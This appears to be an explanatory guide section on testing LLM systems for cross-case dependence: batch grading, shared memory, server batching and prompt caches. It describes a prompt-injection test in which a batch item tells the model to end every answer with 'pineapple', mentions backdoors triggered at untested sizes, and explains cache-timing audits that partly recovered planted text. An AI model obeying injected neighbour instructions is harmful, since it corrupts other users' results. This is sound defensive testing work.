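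## How to test for cross-case dependence

To test for cross-case dependence, a tester holds one case fixed, changes only the other cases and compares the answers. If the answers differ more than ordinary variation would explain, the other cases affected them. Comparing an agent's score with its memory kept and with its memory reset is one version of this test.

### Why one run is not enough

Computer security has a closely related concept called noninterference. As Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined it, a group of users does not interfere with another user if nothing the group does affects what that user sees. Let w be a sequence of commands from all users, p_G(w) the same sequence without the commands of group G, and out_u(w) what user u sees afterwards. G does not interfere with u if

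out_u(w) = out_u(p_G(w)) for every sequence w.

For a grader, removing the other cases means judging one case alone. If each case gets the same verdict alone as it does in every batch, its verdict doesn't depend on the other cases in the batch, so the grader is separable.

The definition can also cover only certain actions. A team might want colleagues to influence one another's answers by editing a project file, but not by chatting privately with the agent. The tester would then remove only the private chats from the sequence and check whether anyone else's answers change.

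A single run can't show that a verdict depended on the other cases in the batch. Suppose a log records that a model judged an answer partly correct in a batch of 25. A separable grader that gives this answer the same verdict in every batch would have left the same log. Clarkson and Schneider explain in *Hyperproperties* (2009) that noninterference is not a property of individual runs, because whether one run is acceptable depends on what the system does in another. An auditor with a year of complete logs but no way to rerun anything therefore can't tell whether neighbours changed a verdict, unless the same case appears more than once.

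If the output is partly random, even two runs are not enough. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that unpredictably outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Both outputs are possible whether the secret is 0 or 1, so nobody can infer the secret from which outputs are possible. But if the system chooses each option a third of the time, it outputs 1 in two-thirds of runs when the secret bit is 1 and in a third when it is 0. Someone testing a model at a temperature above zero should therefore run each condition many times and compare how often each answer occurs.

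The same example shows why a test result may no longer hold after an update. A new version that always outputs the secret bit does only what the old version could already do, yet it reveals the secret completely.

### Map what the cases share

Before running anything, the tester should list everything that more than one case can reach:

- statistics or model weights that the system computes from the cases it is judging;
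- the server batch, the caches, and the account under which requests reach a provider;
- the prompt or the conversation;
- stored notes, examples, files and databases.

For each item, the tester records who can write to it, who can read from it and whether the operator wants one person's case to affect another's through it. Goguen and Meseguer recommend finding out what a community of users needs before writing a formal requirement or trying to verify it.

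The map must cover each request's full route to its final destination. *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) examines relays, which are services such as OpenRouter that pass customers' requests to model providers. A relay may separate two customers on one route but put them under the same account on another. A retry after an error can switch routes, so two requests for the same model at the same address may not have the same protection.

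### Judge the same cases in different company

Suppose a school has 1,000 short answers for testing a grader that receives 25 answers per prompt. The school first grades each answer alone, which takes 1,000 calls. It then shuffles the answers into 40 random batches, grades those, and repeats this with at least two more random groupings. Each grouping adds only 40 calls.

More groupings reveal more of the unstable cases. If an answer would be judged correct in 90% of batches, two random groupings disagree about it with a probability of 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%. With six groupings, there is a 47% chance that at least one differs from the others. In general, if p_i is the share of contexts in which case *i* gets a "yes", the expected flip rate between two random groupings of *n* cases is

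F = (2/n) Σ p_i(1 − p_i).

Without numerical noise, F is zero only if every case gets the same decision in all its contexts.

To separate the effects of order, slot and membership, the tester can copy the design that Xie and Alanwar used:

| Change to the original batch | Order of neighbours | Slot of the case | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the others around the case | new | same | same |
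| Shuffle the whole batch | new | new | same |
| Replace the others, keep the slot | new | same | new |
| Draw a new random grouping | new | new | new |

As in the earlier breakdown for Qwen3-8B, the effect of membership is the change caused by a new grouping minus the change caused by shuffling the whole batch. The effect of the slot is the change caused by a new grouping minus the change caused by replacing the case's neighbours. Shuffling the other cases while the case stays in its slot measures the effect of order directly.

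Holding one case in place while shuffling the other 24 would require a separate prompt for every case. To save calls, Xie and Alanwar kept five slots fixed in each batch, including the first and the last. As a result, the first slot, where verdicts are unusually stable, made up a fifth of the cases they checked but only 1/25 of the cases in a real batch. When they weighted the slots correctly, their estimate of membership's share of the effect fell from 22–44% to 10–30%. Testers who check only some slots should weight them by how common they are in real use.

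The tester also needs to know how often verdicts change for reasons unrelated to the other cases. Two kinds of baseline are useful:

- For rounding noise, send exactly the same prompts again, one at a time instead of many at once. An operator who can run batch-invariant kernels can use their output as a fixed reference, as the tests in *MarginGate* (2026) did.
- For sensitivity to wording, keep each batch as it is but rename the labels of the items or rephrase the instruction without changing its meaning.

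If software decides whether two answers differ, a person should read the pairs it marks as changed, since most of the apparent changes in Kadadekar's refusal study were scoring errors. That person shouldn't know which condition an answer came from. In one part of the study, the scoring model received only the prompt and the response, not the other prompts in the batch.

### How many cases are enough?

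If a change of company affects a share *f* of cases independently, the chance of seeing no change in *n* cases is (1 − f)^n. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the tester needs

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f).

| True flip rate | Cases needed for a 95% chance of seeing a flip |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.16% | about 1,870 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 |

A few dozen cases are enough to reveal the kind of dependence that Xie and Alanwar found in batched grading. Refusal changes are harder to detect. Kadadekar's corrected estimate is that 0.16% of safety prompts show one when the batch size changes. At that rate, a tester who tried 200 safety prompts would have only a 27% chance of seeing a refusal change.

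The calculation also works in reverse. If no verdict changes in *n* cases, the highest flip rate still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, is

f_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If a test of 1,000 cases finds no answers that change when the other cases change, the true rate of such changes could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. A service that makes a million decisions a day could therefore pass this test and still have up to about 3,000 decisions a day that depend on the other cases.

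Answers to cases in the same prompt may flip together, so the correction for grouped test questions applies. With batches of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the required sample rises from 1,870 cases to about 6,400. Studying only one case per batch and using the rest as neighbours reduces this problem but requires many more calls.

### Compare each case with its own baseline

The school now has two facts about each answer, whether its decision changed when the batches were redrawn and whether it changed when the labels were renamed. Suppose regrouping changed 140 of the 1,000 decisions and new labels changed 60, with 30 answers in both groups. Then *b* = 110 decisions changed only with regrouping, and *c* = 30 changed only with the new labels. The difference between the two flip rates is

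(b − c)/n = (110 − 30)/1,000 = 8 percentage points,

and its standard error is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(140 − 6.4)/1,000 ≈ 1.2 points.

The 95% interval therefore runs from about 5.7 to 10.3 points. The 30 answers that changed both times cancel out because they count equally under both changes.

McNemar's test, which Kadadekar used, is based on the same two numbers. If regrouping were no more disruptive than new labels, each of the 140 decisions that changed only once would be equally likely to have changed under either one. A split of 110 to 30 would then almost never happen by chance. A split of 8 to 4 could easily happen by chance, so the school would need many more answers to detect a difference if the flip rate were low.

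The standard error formula treats the answers as independent. To allow for answers that change together, the school can use a bootstrap. Software draws 40 batches at random from the original 40, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculates the difference. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives the interval.

The school should decide beforehand how large a difference would matter. For their two additional tasks, Xie and Alanwar required the lower end of the interval to be at least two points above zero. The school should also compare regrouping with the most disruptive of its harmless edits, because picking an edit that changes almost nothing could make regrouping look worse.

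### Check what earlier users leave behind

Testing for dependence through shared state requires a different procedure, because one user's case may affect another's long after it was handled. The tester saves a copy of the agent's memory, asks a question as user C and records the answer. They then restore the copy, have user B make a request, and ask C's question again. Yang and colleagues used this kind of comparison to measure contamination in their hospital and Slack agents. Repeating C's question several times from the untouched copy shows how much the answer varies without B's request.

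The tester should also compare the stored files before and after B's visit, because B may have left something that C's question doesn't retrieve but another question would. A nearly empty memory exaggerates the risk, so the tester should repeat the test with a memory of realistic size.

A tester can check for leaked text by planting a unique marker, or canary, in one user's request and looking for it elsewhere. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) describes tests that put a different marker in each prompt to AI systems that people run on their own computers. When a marker turned up in the program's memory, in a file or in another user's context, the researchers could tell which request it came from.

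A marker is the closest thing to an exception to the rule that one run can't show a violation. There are about 3.7 × 10^15 strings of ten letters and digits, so a model is extremely unlikely to produce a particular one by chance. If B's string appears in C's answer, the tester already knows that the answer would not have contained it without B's visit.

A marker detects only copied text, so it would not have detected the stored definition of "last year" that misled the hospital agent. The tester should also plant a distinctive preference, such as giving all temperatures in kelvin, and check whether the answers other users get follow it.

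### Try hostile neighbours

Testing with random neighbours shows how a system behaves in ordinary use. If one participant can gain from changing another's result, the tester also has to choose neighbours that are likely to change it. In a prompt batch, for example, one item might tell the model to end every answer with "pineapple". The tester counts how many of the other answers end with that word, then repeats the test with the instruction in the first, a middle and the last slot, because its position affected the success rate in earlier experiments.

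Attacks through the server need neighbours with unusual numerical effects, such as very large activations or many tokens that go to the same expert. Finding them requires a record of which requests the server processed together, and usually a private copy of the model. Kadadekar's test of other users' prompts mostly lacked such a record.

The sample-size formulas don't apply to attackers. A flip rate of 0.1% means that random neighbours rarely change the answer, but an attacker who finds a combination that does can use it every time. No number of failed attacks puts an upper limit on what a better attacker could do.

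### Trace every path through a model

For the server batch, there is a method that doesn't depend on sampling. Küchler and colleagues built the Batch Isolation Checker, the tool that found unintended leaks between requests in 269 public model files. It analyses a model's computation graph, which lists every operation and which results feed into which others. The check has three stages:

1. The checker gives each user's part of the input a numbered label. The model's weights get a neutral label because they belong to no user.
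2. It goes through the graph and works out, for every number the model would compute, whose input could have influenced it.
3. It compares the labels on each user's output with the label that should be there. Any other user's label means a possible leak.

Keeping a full list of users for every number would take too much memory, so the checker keeps only the smallest and largest user labels. If the model adds two numbers that both depend on user 3, the result has the labels (3, 3). If it adds a number from user 3 to one from user 7, the result has the labels (3, 7). Two different labels mean that more than one user is involved, and the checker doesn't need to identify the others. Later operations can only lower the smallest label or raise the largest, so labels that differ can't become equal again.

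Dynamic quantization fails this check because it computes its scale from the minimum and maximum of all activations in the batch. With eight users, the scale has the labels (1, 8), and so does every number the model rounds with it.

Because the labels don't depend on what the users write, one successful check covers every possible text of the size tested, which no amount of sampling could do.

Besides finding the 269 leaking files, the checker proved that 361 of the 1,680 files kept users separate. It reached neither result for the other 1,050. The checker works only if the size of every array is known in advance and it has a rule for every type of operation, which isn't yet the case for all models. It took less than 30 minutes even for the most complex models it could analyse.

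Each proof applies to one set of input sizes. A hidden backdoor could activate only at a different size, so an operator has to check every size the server will use. The proof also assumes that the rest of the system works correctly. It wouldn't reveal a compiler bug, a cache that mixes up two prompts or a difference in response times. It also wouldn't reveal ordinary rounding differences, because the labels record which numbers go into a sum but not how the processor splits up the sum. If a teacher puts 25 pupils' answers into one prompt, the checker treats them as a single user's input.

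*Here is a GIFT* (2026) applies the same general idea, tracking where information flows, to the GPU so that users' data stays separate while a server is running.

### Audit a prompt cache by timing it

Customers of a commercial service can't inspect its computation graph, but they can measure its response times. Gu and colleagues developed an audit that detects whether one user's prompt speeds up the response to another's. The tester controls two accounts, "victim" and "attacker", and collects two sets of times:

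- For a miss, the attacker sends a new prompt of 5,000 random letters. Nobody has sent it before, so it can't be in the cache.
- For a possible hit, the victim sends a new random prompt. The attacker then sends one with the same first 95% and a different ending.

The tester collects 250 response times for possible cache hits and 250 for misses, in random order, so that a busy period on the network affects both. If the accounts don't share a cache, both sets come from the same distribution. The audit checks this with a one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. At every response time, the test subtracts the share of misses that were faster from the share of possible hits that were faster, and it uses the largest difference.

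Gu and colleagues counted a gap as a detection only if one that large would have a probability below 10^−8 without caching. With 250 timings of each kind, the probability for a gap *g* is roughly e^(−250g²), so the gap has to be at least 27 percentage points. This strict threshold makes a false alarm extremely unlikely even across many providers, whereas the usual 5% threshold could produce almost one false alarm on average in a survey of 17.

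The tester can find out how widely a service shares its cache by changing which accounts play the two roles. Gu and colleagues began with one account in both roles, then used two users in the same organisation, and finally two users in different organisations. They stopped when they no longer detected caching.

A large service may have several servers with separate caches, so the attacker's prompt may reach a server that hasn't cached the victim's. Of the services where Gu and colleagues found caching, most needed only one request from the victim, but two needed 25. An audit with 25 requests per sample uses about 34 million input tokens, which cost between $1.69 and $8.44 for the chat models they tested.

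The audit found caching at eight of the 17 providers. For one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model, it detected cache sharing within an organisation but not between organisations, as both companies' documentation described.

The audit by Gu and colleagues missed at least one cache. DeepSeek's responses reported how many tokens came from the cache, so the researchers knew they had produced cache hits, but the response times showed no difference. The audit can therefore show that a service shares a cache, but it can't rule out sharing.

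Fahey found that when one account contacted Groq directly, cached responses were about two-thirds slower on average than uncached ones. A test that looks only for faster responses might miss such a cache.

Timing tests also fail to detect sharing when it is rare. When Fahey reached OpenAI through OpenRouter, 4.8% of requests reused another user's text. That rate can create a gap of only about five points, far below the 27 that the audit needs. The sharing showed up only in the token counts.

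### What outsiders can do

If a service reports how many tokens came from the cache, a customer can use four requests to test whether accounts share that cache. Sun and colleagues use two accounts, Alice's and Bob's, and two new random texts, P and P′, both long enough for the provider to cache.

| Request | Cached tokens if the accounts share a cache | Cached tokens if they don't |
|---|---|---|
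| Alice sends P | 0 | 0 |
| Bob sends P | more than 0 | 0 |
| Alice sends P again | more than 0 | more than 0 |
| Bob sends P′ | 0 | 0 |

Alice repeats her own text in the third request because zero cached tokens for Bob could mean either that the caches are separate or that the provider never stored P. If Alice also gets zero, the test is inconclusive. The last request checks that the service doesn't report cached tokens for every long prompt. The tester needs a new P for each run of the test, because Bob's request may have put the old one in the cache.

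With this test, Sun and colleagues found that accounts shared a cache for 12 of 28 models on OpenRouter. Those 12 models carried 33.7% of the text volume they considered. The test shows that somebody with access to the same cache sent P, but it doesn't identify the sender. It also doesn't show that a stranger could recover an unknown prompt, which requires stable routing and many more requests. On one route, Sun and colleagues recovered part of a planted text, eight positions that together carried 16 bits of information.

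To find the cause, they changed one part of the route at a time and kept the prompts the same. If the sharing stops when Bob has a separate account with the provider, but Alice still gets hits on her own text, the shared account was the cause.

Outsiders can test other routes only if they control the other cases. Two colleagues with accounts on the same office agent can plant a preference in one account and look for it in the other. A teacher can submit the same essay alongside different sets of others. When a regulator publishes its formula, as Ofqual did, anyone can recalculate a pupil's grade with one classmate added. But a job applicant can't choose which other applications share a prompt with theirs, and a chatbot's user can't choose the other requests in their server batch.

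A user can send the same prompt at busy and quiet times, but a difference in the answers doesn't prove that other people's requests caused it, because the provider may have changed the model or the hardware in between. Outsiders should use only accounts they control and invented text, so that a successful test doesn't expose anyone's private data. For what they can't test this way, they depend on what the operator publishes.

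### What to publish

An operator's report on cross-case dependence should include:

- the exact versions of the model and the serving software, the number format, the batch sizes and the prompt, since the result may not hold after any of them changes;
- the map of what cases share, with the kinds of influence that the operator intends;
- the number of cases and groupings, how the tester chose them, and the lowest flip rate that the test could reliably detect;
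- the flip rate between random groupings and the rate between a case alone and in company, each with its baseline, the difference and an interval;
- the direction of the changes, such as from pass to fail, and the rates for groups of people who might be affected differently;
- the results with hostile neighbours, separate from the random ones, with a description of what the attacker knew and controlled;
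- the routes that nobody tested.

The school would report that regrouping changed 14% of decisions and renaming labels changed 6%, a difference of 8 percentage points. If it also publishes the verdict on each answer in each grouping, with names removed, others can check the comparison and look for patterns the school missed.
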